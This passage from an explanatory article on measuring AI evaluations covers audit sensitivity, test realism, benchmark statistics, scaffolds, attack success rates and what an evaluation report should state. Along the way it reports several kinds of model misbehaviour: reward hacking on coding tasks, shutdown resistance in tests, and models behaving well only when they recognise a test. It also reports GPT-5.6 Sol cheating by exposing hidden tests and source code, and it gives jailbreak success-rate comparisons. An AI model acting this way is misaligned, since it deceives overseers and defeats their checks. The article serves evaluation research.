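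So planted flaws can be either easier or harder to find than natural ones. Evaluators can help learn which by including some natural flaws among the controls. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 often tried to prevent its own shutdown in tests, though nobody intended either behavior. An audit for reward hacking that can't detect it in Claude Sonnet 3.7 is unlikely to be very useful. But we know about these flaws because existing tests found them, so they can't represent the flaws that existing tests miss.

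Sensitivity also depends on the auditor's strength. AuditBench used one of Anthropic's smaller models with a modest budget, so a better auditor might have a much higher sensitivity on the same 56 models. The 58% applies to that combination of agent, tools and models, and quoting it as the sensitivity of alignment audits in general would be misleading.

### When the model recognises the test

The other main objection implies a clearer direction of error. A positive control usually misbehaves even when it suspects a test, because its developers trained it to, but a capable model with a natural flaw might behave well whenever it suspects one. Kaur points out that the sensitivity measured on the control would then overstate the evaluation's sensitivity to the natural flaw.

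The loss of sensitivity can be large. For the procedure with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false fail rate, the real sensitivity falls to 18% if a flawed model recognises 80% of the audits and behaves perfectly in all of those. With a base rate of 10%, a model that passes then has a 9.2% chance of having the flaw, not the 1.2% that the measured rates imply. Passing the audit therefore barely lowers the chance of a flaw from the base rate, and the controls did not reveal the problem.

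Repeating the audit adds no evidence if the model recognises it every time. Kaur describes a model that adopts one policy for the whole evaluation once it infers that it is being tested. Every result then depends on that one decision.

One response is to make audits harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, first needed a way to measure realism. Earlier researchers had checked whether models mentioned being tested, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Others had asked a model to rate a transcript's realism, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled transcripts of real use as tests.

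Kissane and colleagues instead show a language model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask it which is the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chooses wrongly. If the model couldn't tell the difference, the rate would be 50%.

Researchers ran 50 audits in which Petri asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program with an impossible test and forbade it to change the tests. In the standard version, Petri invented the surrounding code and instructions, and the realism win rate was 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the researchers supplied real instructions, tool definitions and code from actual projects.

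The greater realism didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. One explanation is that its cheating doesn't depend on whether it suspects a test, which would make the existing audits more trustworthy. Another is that the new audits were still too easy to recognise, since 32.8% is well short of 50%. Kissane and colleagues add that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure which situation it is in. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

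Realistic surroundings helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the realism win rate stayed near 0% even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Scenarios like this matter most for severe risks. The method also failed to make audits of ordinary chat more realistic. Each test had only 25 to 30 real transcripts for comparison.

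Some suspicion of being tested might carry over into real use. The judge was also more likely to call a real conversation a test if it contained a harmful request. If a model treated every dangerous opportunity as a probable test, it would behave well in real cases too, and the audit would be more accurate than its realism win rate suggests. But when Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests from real users, the models mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time. Even allowing for suspicions the models didn't mention, this is weak support for relying on such caution.

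Positive controls could measure the effect directly. Hua and colleagues (2025), among others, have built models that behave differently when they believe they are being evaluated. An evaluator could run the standard audit and the more realistic one on several such models, on models that misbehave whether or not they believe they are being evaluated, and on sound models. The difference in detection rates between the first two groups would show how much sensitivity the standard audit loses when models recognise it, and whether the more realistic audit loses less. The estimate would still understate the loss for a model that is better at recognising tests than the controls are.

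## How the result depends on the test suite and the setup

Two evaluators can test the same model for the same thing, grade every answer correctly and still publish different pass rates. They may have chosen questions that differ in content or difficulty, run the model with different software, or disagreed about what counts as a failure. Some of these choices can change the pass rate by more than ten percentage points.

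### The questions on the benchmark and the questions like them

A benchmark score can describe how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, or how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

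Most readers want generalized accuracy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that people who report that a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly rarely care about those particular 500, and expect the result to hold for other questions. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the goal is to pass those specific items, such as when a developer checks that an update hasn't broken 500 functions that customers use.

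The average score can serve as the estimate of both, but its uncertainty differs. Suppose an evaluator puts each of *n* questions to a model *K* times, and the model answers question *j* correctly with probability *p*<sub>*j*</sub>. Let *W* be the average of *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>), which is high when the model is inconsistent on the same question, and let *B* be the variance of *p*<sub>*j*</sub> between questions. The variance of the average score is

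- *W*/(*nK*) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy;
- *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*) as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

Repeated runs reduce only the term with *W*. To reduce *B*/*n*, the evaluator needs more questions.

GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Suppose a model always gets 70% of them right, never gets 10% right, and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its expected score is 80%, *W* is 0.05 and *B* is 0.11, which gives these 95% margins of error:

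| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 points | ±4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.6 points |

The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*, gives ±5.6 points after one run. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, confirms that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. It also warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. With ten runs per question, a three-point lead could be quite certain on these 198 questions but disappear on a different 198.

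It is harder to say which population the questions represent, because benchmark developers rarely choose them at random. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the web framework Django supplies nearly half of that benchmark's 500 problems, and five of its twelve projects supply over 80%. The problems all come from fixes that maintainers accepted and that also changed the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Annotators then removed problems with unclear descriptions. Generalized accuracy on SWE-bench Verified therefore covers other bug reports that would have passed the same filters, and these are a small part of what programmers do. The population is even vaguer for a set of harmful requests, since it consists of whatever else the same people might have written.

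### A statistical model with a term for each question

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of regression that other fields have used for a long time. In its textbook form, which is not NIST's own notation, the equation for model *i* and question *j* is

log[*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>)] = θ<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*</sub>, with *b*<sub>*j*</sub> ~ Normal(0, σ²).

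Here *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability of a correct answer, θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's ability and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> is the question's difficulty. The regression is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed unknown and each difficulty as a random draw from a population. Treating difficulty as random allows conclusions about questions nobody has asked yet. Defence testers treat test days as random draws in the same way. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that this accounts for day-to-day variation in a system's performance and lets the results apply beyond the days of the trial.

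Suppose θ is 2 and σ is 2. The model then answers a question of average difficulty correctly 88% of the time, a question one standard deviation harder 50% of the time, and a question one standard deviation easier 98% of the time. Its generalized accuracy, averaged over the whole population of questions, is about 77%. This is lower than 88% because accuracy falls more on harder questions than it rises on easier ones.

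NIST's researchers applied their method to 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, and the intervals on GPQA Diamond were narrower. The precision depends on additional assumptions, such as the assumption in the textbook form of the method that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. That is false if one model has memorised some of the hard questions. According to NIST, evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, which can reveal problems in the benchmark's design.

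Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond had particularly high estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The difficulty labels that the question writers assigned were only weakly related to these estimates. Either different questions are hard for models and for people, or the labels were wrong. In both cases, an evaluator can't make two suites equally hard for a model by matching the human labels.

The method also separates *B* from *W*. The models in one comparison scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table task varied less across repeated runs of the same question, but more from question to question, than their results on the logic task. An evaluator should therefore add questions to make the table score more precise, while repeated runs would help more on the logic task.

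*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses the same kind of regression to compare several models on questions about research papers, with a random effect for each paper. It found no strong evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That doesn't establish that the five are equally good, because a study with too few papers would give the same result.

### Changing only the mix of easy and hard items

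Annotators estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. They put 39% of the problems under 15 minutes and 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, which leaves 9% above an hour. Suppose an agent takes that benchmark and a second one with more long problems, and its success rate for each length of problem is the same on both:

| Engineer's time | Agent's success rate | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Share of harder suite |
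|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 90% | 39% | 10% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 70% | 52% | 30% |
| Over 1 hour | 40% | 9% | 60% |
| **Pass rate** | | **75%** | **54%** |

The agent's score falls 21 points although the agent has not changed. A second agent that scored five points higher in every row would score 59% on the harder suite. Anyone who compared that 59% with the first agent's 75% would pick the weaker agent.

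The result of a safety suite can similarly depend on its mix of requests. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 0.5% of blatant requests and 10% of indirect ones. It passes 97% of a suite in which 74% of the requests are blatant, but only 92% of one in which 20% are. Unlike in the spectrum effect, the grader here makes no errors, and the mix changes how often the model actually fails.

Evaluators can make such results comparable by publishing the pass rate for each category. Readers can then calculate the pass rate for any mix they care about:

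pass rate = Σ (share of category *k*) × (pass rate in category *k*).

Results broken down by category are only as reliable as the categories. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four of the problems labelled "under 15 minutes", and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Success rates are also uncertain when a category contains few problems. Only three problems in SWE-bench Verified are estimated to take more than four hours, and an agent that solved all three might still have a success rate as low as 37% on problems of that length, by the same calculation as for the 29-crack test.

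### How the evaluator runs the model

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* follows a benchmark run from the prompt to the computer that hosts the model and examines how much each step can change the score. GPQA Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark gets, yet four popular programs for running it word the prompt differently and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1.

These differences mattered little. When Epoch ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences in score weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs of one configuration varied about as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports the range as an effect of configuration without this caveat. Epoch also found that developers' published GPQA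 Diamond scores match independent runs, so the prompt is probably a minor concern for modern reasoning models on tests this simple.

#### Scaffolds

Agents need a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI.

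Scaffolds can also change which model looks better. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. GPT-4o scored 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek's model leads by 24 points when both models use Agentless, but the two look equal if DeepSeek's score comes from Brand and Denain's tools. Part of the gap between DeepSeek's two scores may come from extra attempts, because some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the best one. Another cause is that some models couldn't use Brand and Denain's tools reliably, and a model that fails to call a tool fails the problem.

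Epoch found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. They can now make little difference to the top scores on SWE-bench Verified. On 1 September 2026, the top eight models on the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored 93% to 97% using the same scaffold. These scores are well above the 83.6% that OpenAI's audit implied a perfect solver would get, so we can learn little from them about how much scaffolds affect scores on a benchmark that models haven't mastered.

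The right scaffold depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities needs the second approach, because a low score from a poor scaffold is falsely reassuring. Even a standard scaffold isn't entirely neutral, since developers train their models to work with some scaffolds more than others.

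#### Providers and missing items

Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch found that the choice of host affected the score of every model it tested. GLM-4.6's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from about 80% with the best hosts to below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's account of Epoch's results. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and others returned empty or truncated answers. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed alike at low, medium and high.

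Epoch deliberately counted these errors as wrong answers to show how a host can affect a score, and it removes nearly all of them from the results on its own benchmarking site. In a safety test, the same errors would raise the score, since empty replies usually pass. If a model gave harmful replies to 6% of prompts, and the host returned nothing for a random half of all prompts, the pass rate would rise from 94% to 97%.

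Evaluators also drop items they can't run. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its models o3 and o4-mini, and Epoch AI uses 484. A model that solved 350 of OpenAI's 477 would score 73.4%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 70.0% to 74.6%. The difference is modest but large enough to reverse a close comparison.

### What counts as a failure

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers, which METR (2026) published together:

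| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a method the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

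The results differ so much because the test suite has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which success falls to 50%. If an agent still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length is greater than that of any task tested. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

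METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring what an agent achieves within the rules, but it could understate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that it always could have. Scoring the attempts under both rules is therefore like following the FDA's advice to count unclear results first one way and then the other, and here the two results differ by a factor of at least 24. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it could solve honestly as on tasks it couldn't.

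Even the lowest figure depends on how much cheating METR caught, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule. METR says the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the effect of the counting rule depends on the setup. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

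An alignment evaluation would count the same runs as failures, however well the agent did the task. Stricter definitions of success have large effects elsewhere too, as maintainers' reviews showed in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with under attack. Developers compare these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, and researchers compare them to claim that one attack is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, gives two conditions that together are enough to make such a comparison meaningful.

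They call the first conceptual coherence. Each rate estimates an underlying probability, and comparing the two probabilities has to make sense. The second is measurement validity, which requires each rate to be a good estimate of its probability. To define the probability, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which requests an attacker might make, what information and resources the attacker has, and how they combine several attempts at one request.

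#### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the first condition to a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model from Meta. The reported success rates were 89% for the new attack and 31% for the established one.

The researchers had tested the established attack on one reply per request. For the new attack, they generated 8 replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising. This comes close to counting a success whenever any of the 392 is harmful. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

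1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> = 98%.

The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show that the new attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives the established attack 392 attempts.

They also reran part of the experiment with 49 replies at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. The second rate can rise without the first because it also depends on how the risk is spread over the requests. If a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, both rates are 20%. If it instead complies with every request 20% of the time, the rate for one reply is still 20%, but the rate for the best of 49 is almost 100%.

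Both rates are valid. The rate for one reply is closer to what an ordinary user would encounter, and the rate for many replies is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. But comparing one with the other is a mistake. Readers often can't spot it because, as Chouldechova and colleagues found, papers frequently define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Recalculating the rate later is usually impossible unless the researchers kept detailed logs.

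#### Equal models with unequal scores

Measurement error can also make a comparison unfair when the underlying probabilities are comparable, even if the grader is equally accurate on both models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader grades 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it has 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity on the first model, and 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on the second, the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

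The requests themselves may be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that complies with invalid requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

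### Test prompts and real use

A pass rate predicts behaviour in use only if the test prompts resemble what people will send. Kaur compared the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words in the prompts and a neural network's representation of their meaning. By both measures, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages.

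The comparison supports only Kaur's claim that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use and the benchmarks imitate attackers, so the two ought to differ, as Kaur acknowledges. The benchmarks could still be close to real attacks, but nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks to check them against. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Text similarity is also an indirect measure, because a model may respond the same way to prompts that look nothing alike.

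An upper limit on the failure rate applies to the population of prompts the test is drawn from, which may differ from real requests. Suppose a model fails on every request in a certain language, which accounts for 0.1% of that population but 5% of real requests. A test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of including none in that language. If it includes none and the model passes everything else, the evaluator will report an upper limit of 0.57%, when the failure rate in use is at least 5%. To extend the limit to real use, the evaluator has to assume something about how the two populations are related, and should state that assumption.

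Capability benchmarks have a similar gap. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and told NIST that their preliminary results agree with field reports that agents do worse in real deployments than on benchmarks.

### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

If pass rates depend on so many choices, perhaps readers should ignore the percentages and look only at which model comes first. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks drove progress because rankings of models carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures don't.

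Image recognition provides strong evidence that models largely keep their ranking when the dataset changes. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, the field's main benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate*. *ImageNot* (2024) was a harsher test, using a dataset of the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, full of noisy web images. According to Hardt, who took part in this work, the main model designs of the ImageNet era came out in the same order when trained from scratch on the new dataset.

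Hardt doesn't extend this conclusion to language models. In the image experiments, every model trained on the same data, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data and rarely disclose it. One model may rank above another because its developer trained it on more material that resembles the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared rankings of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and found that a ranking on one benchmark was a poor guide to the ranking on another. When they fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data before testing, the rankings agreed well. Even within a single model family, where rankings had sometimes differed sharply between benchmarks, the order became nearly the same on all of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), suggests that the disagreement reflects how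 much each model had already been trained on each kind of task.

This remedy is useful for choosing a model to develop further, but less so for safety claims, because fine-tuning produces a different model from the one people will use. If a model does badly on a safety test because its developer never trained it on such requests, its users will experience that weakness.

#### Rankings from many tasks

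Language model rankings often combine many tasks. Hardt points out that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders, even though the leaders themselves have not changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on the third, and the model with the lowest sum of ranks leads. A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 against B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Now add two models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead.

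Averaging the scores avoids this fault, but the average still depends on the mix of items. Suppose one agent solves 95% of short problems, 70% of medium ones and 20% of long ones, and another solves 85%, 70% and 50%. With SWE-bench Verified's mix, the first agent scores higher, 75% to 74%. On the harder suite, the second scores higher, 60% to 43%. The order is sure to hold for every mix only if one agent is at least as good as the other in every category.

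Close rankings also depend on very few items. On Vals AI's leaderboard, first place had 97.0% and second place 96.4%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the gap is wide, the evaluator ran both models in the same way, and one model leads in every category. The studies behind Hardt's argument all measured capabilities, so it is unclear whether safety rankings are equally stable. A developer choosing between two versions of a model could reasonably rely on a ranking that meets these conditions. But a ranking doesn't show how often a model fails, and even the safest of five models may fail on one request in ten. The developer also needs to know the better version's failure rate to decide whether it is safe enough to release.

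## What an evaluation report should state

Suppose a developer has to choose between two systems and knows only that system A passed 97% of a 1,000-item safety suite and system B passed 94%. The usual 95% intervals, 95.9% to 98.1% for A and 92.5% to 95.5% for B, don't overlap, so A seems clearly safer.

But the two pass rates came from different graders. A's grader has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and B's has 95% and 96%. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula puts B ahead:

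| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 30 | 60 |
| Real failures among the flags | 20 | 21 |
| False fails | 10 | 39 |
| Real failures that the grader missed | 14 | 1 |
| Corrected failure rate | 3.4% | 2.2% |

The new order isn't reliable either. If the evaluators measured each grader's error rates on 200 labelled failures and 200 labelled sound answers, the margins of error are about 2.9 points for A and 3.3 points for B. The difference between the systems is 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. A's grader has a measured specificity of 99% because it wrongly flagged two of the 200 sound answers. If it had wrongly flagged four, A's corrected failure rate would be 1.7% and A would lead again.

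With 1,000 items per system, more labels alone could not bring the margin on the difference below 2.4 points, even if they gave the evaluators both graders' exact error rates. To reduce the margin to 1.2 points, the evaluators would need about 10,000 items and 4,000 labelled sound answers for each system.

Having people read the flags takes much less work, since there are only 90 of them. If the reviewers correctly discard the false fails, specificity no longer matters, and the margin on the difference falls from 4.4 points to 1.8. With about 2,400 items per system and 216 flags to read, the margin falls to 1.2.

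### The minimum report

Readers can do these calculations only if the evaluators publish the numbers behind the pass rate. The following ten fields are enough for most purposes. The entries are invented, but they fit system A.

| Field | Entry for system A | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A gives a harmful reply to at most 6.3% of requests like those tested | Check whether the result bears on their decision |
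| Trials | 1,000 unrelated requests, one reply each, no failed runs | Look for repeated, related or missing trials |
| Failures observed | 30 flags, not yet reviewed by people | Recalculate the pass rate |
| Grader errors | Flagged 120 of 200 labelled failures and 2 of 200 labelled sound replies | Correct the pass rate |
| Controls | Evaluation flagged 18 of 20 models with a planted flaw and 1 of 20 sound models | Calculate how much a pass should change their opinion |
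| Detection limit | A failure rate of 4.8%, detected with 95% probability | See which failure rates the test could easily miss |
| Choice of items | Contractors wrote them from the usage policy; 70% blatant, 30% indirect; results for each group | Recalculate the result for a different mix |
| Setup | Model version, instructions, tools, temperature, safeguards, host | Judge whether the result applies to the product, or repeat the test |
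| Interval | 0.5% to 6.3%, two-sided 95%, including grader error | Compare the result with an acceptable rate |
| What it could not have found | Failures in long conversations or in languages other than English | Decide what other evidence they need |

#### The claim and the trials

A report should state its claim first because the same result can support one decision and be useless for another. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a position paper from Microsoft, advises evaluators to begin with the decision and write down the exact claim it requires. For example, one verified case of a model giving real help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access to the model. But testers who searched hard for that case can't treat their success rate as an estimate of how often the model gives such help to ordinary users.

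The claim also must not go beyond the evidence. When failures may be as rare as 1 in 10,000 and a laboratory sees none in the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Kaur wants it to publish the upper limit of 1 in 174 on the failure rate instead of announcing that it observed no harmful outputs.

Kaur asks evaluators to state what counts as one trial (a prompt, a reply or a whole red-teaming campaign), the exact number of trials, the number of replies per prompt and the correlation between related trials. The failure count has to use the same unit. When trials are related, Kaur also asks for two intervals, one from the plain counts and one that models the correlation, so that readers can see how much the correlation changes the interval.

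#### The failures

Evaluators of an AI agent also have to state what they checked when counting failures. Palia and colleagues distinguish between what an agent says it did, the request it sent to a tool, the tool's response, the actual change in the system, and whether the agent had permission to make it. A grader that reads only the agent's final message would pass an agent that says it issued a refund when no money moved, and also one that issued a real refund to someone who doesn't own the account.

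A count of confirmed failures sets a minimum on the true number of failures, even when nobody knows the grader's sensitivity. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, make this argument about content moderation. When a social media platform removes a post and then restores it on appeal, it concedes a mistake. Many people never appeal, so the number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes, but it can serve as a minimum. If a platform promised that at most 3% of its removals would be wrong, and it has reversed 47,000 out of a million, then at least 4.7% were wrong and it has broken the promise.

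By the same reasoning, if reviewers confirm 20 of system A's 30 flags, A failed on at least 2% of the items. A low sensitivity would mean the true figure is higher. This minimum depends on the reviewers being right. Agarwal and colleagues' work is purely theoretical and includes no results from a real platform.

#### The error rates and the controls

Evaluators should report the counts behind each error rate. A sensitivity of 60% could mean the grader caught 3 of 5 failures or 120 of 200. The 95% confidence interval is 15% to 95% in the first case and 53% to 67% in the second. Evaluators should also say who labelled the answers and give separate figures for each important kind of failure.

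The report should also give counts for the controls. The invented entry gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11 for a pass, but with only 20 models of each kind, the true ratio could plausibly be 0.42. Readers couldn't work this out from "90% detection rate" alone.

#### The detection limit

The detection limit depends on the grader's error rates and the size of the test. On a model that never failed, A's grader would flag about 10 of the 1,000 items, with a standard deviation of 3.1 from run to run. If the evaluators knew the specificity exactly, the chemists' formula would give a detection limit of about 2.2%.

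The evaluators estimated the specificity from only 200 answers, however, so they are unsure how many false fails to expect. This raises the standard deviation to 7.7. Reliably detecting a problem then takes about 3.29 × 7.7 + 2.71 = 28 extra flags. Each percentage point of real failures adds 5.9 flags, so the detection limit is about 4.8%. The evaluators could more than halve this limit by labelling more sound answers, without running any more test items.

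#### The items, the setup and the blind spots

Evaluators should say who wrote the items, what the writers were trying to represent, and which items were later dropped. Kaur would add measures of how much the prompts differ from each kind of real use, how consistently the model responds to rewordings of the same request, and how often new kinds of attack succeed compared with familiar ones.

The description of the setup has to cover anything that differs between the test and the product. Palia and colleagues include permissions, data sources, human approvals and whether the tools in the test were real or simulated. They also want evaluators to state which changes would require a new test. For instance, a result for a model without email access doesn't show that the model will keep information confidential once a company connects it to employees' inboxes.

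The last field is the easiest to fill with vague disclaimers such as "no evaluation is perfect." Specific limits are more useful. If a report states "we tested no conversation longer than ten turns," a company with long support chats knows it needs another test. Palia and colleagues let evaluators enter "not assessed" in any field, or "withheld" with a reason. Either is better than a blank, because readers can't tell from a blank whether anyone considered the question.

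### Failure found, none found, uninformative

An evaluation that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. If the only verdicts are "pass" and "fail", such an evaluation counts as a pass. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: a finding, no finding, and uninformative.

Simple arithmetic can show that a check is uninformative. Suppose a platform promises an error rate of at most 3% but allows appeals against only 2% of its removals. Even if it reversed every one of those removals, the reversal rate would be 2%, still within the promised 3%. A low number of reversals therefore shouldn't reassure anyone, because the check couldn't expose a broken promise however bad the moderation was.

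For an AI evaluation, the evaluators first name the lowest failure rate that matters to the decision. They report "failure found" if there are too many flags for false fails to explain, or if reviewers confirm a failure. Otherwise, they report "none found" if the detection limit is at or below the lowest rate that matters, and "uninformative" if it is higher.

With system A's suite and grader, more than about 22 flags would count as a finding. Suppose a later version of A gets only 12 flags, and reviewers confirm none of them:

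| Result | The decision requires detecting a 5% failure rate | The decision requires detecting a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 flags | Failure found | Failure found |
| 12 flags, none confirmed | None found | Uninformative |

"Failure found" means that the system has failures, and the interval shows how common they may be. It doesn't automatically mean that the system is unacceptable. "None found" should always appear with the rate it refers to, as in "none found at 5%", because a developer could otherwise get a reassuring verdict by choosing a rate so high that any test would detect it.

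The evaluators have to choose the rate before they see the results. After seeing 12 flags, a developer who was worried about a 1% failure rate might decide that only 5% mattered. Agarwal and colleagues require platforms to declare the boundary before they extract the data and to publish it with the result, but they don't say what it should be.

An AI evaluator can stop testing as soon as the confirmed failures are enough to rule out deployment, but needs to run the full number of trials before reporting that it found none. Similarly, the platform with 47,000 eventual reversals would exceed its 3% limit after about 64% of them had arrived, so it could report the breach without waiting for the rest.

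A comparison can also be uninformative. With 1,000 items per system and unreviewed flags, the comparison of A and B has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about six points. The report should therefore describe the result on which system is safer as "uninformative", which is different from finding that they are equally safe.

Readers can't identify every uninformative test from its detection limit, because the limit is valid only if the flaw appears in the test as often as in real use. For example, more repetitions of the self-exfiltration scenario in the *Beam Model Technical Report* would not have made it informative about the models that never noticed the approaching shutdown.

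Palia and colleagues include a similar category, "indeterminate", among their five ways to classify evidence. They warn evaluators not to turn an indeterminate result into a positive safety claim, and they allow "insufficient evidence" as the outcome of a decision. Without such safeguards, a developer whose tests are too weak to find anything could release a model after a series of "uninformative" verdicts. The release rule therefore has to treat "uninformative" as a reason to wait or to get other evidence, as Jeon's repaired release gate does when a result can't be determined.

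### What existing proposals ask for

Most proposals for better evaluation reports ask for intervals. Far fewer ask how often the evaluation misses a failure.

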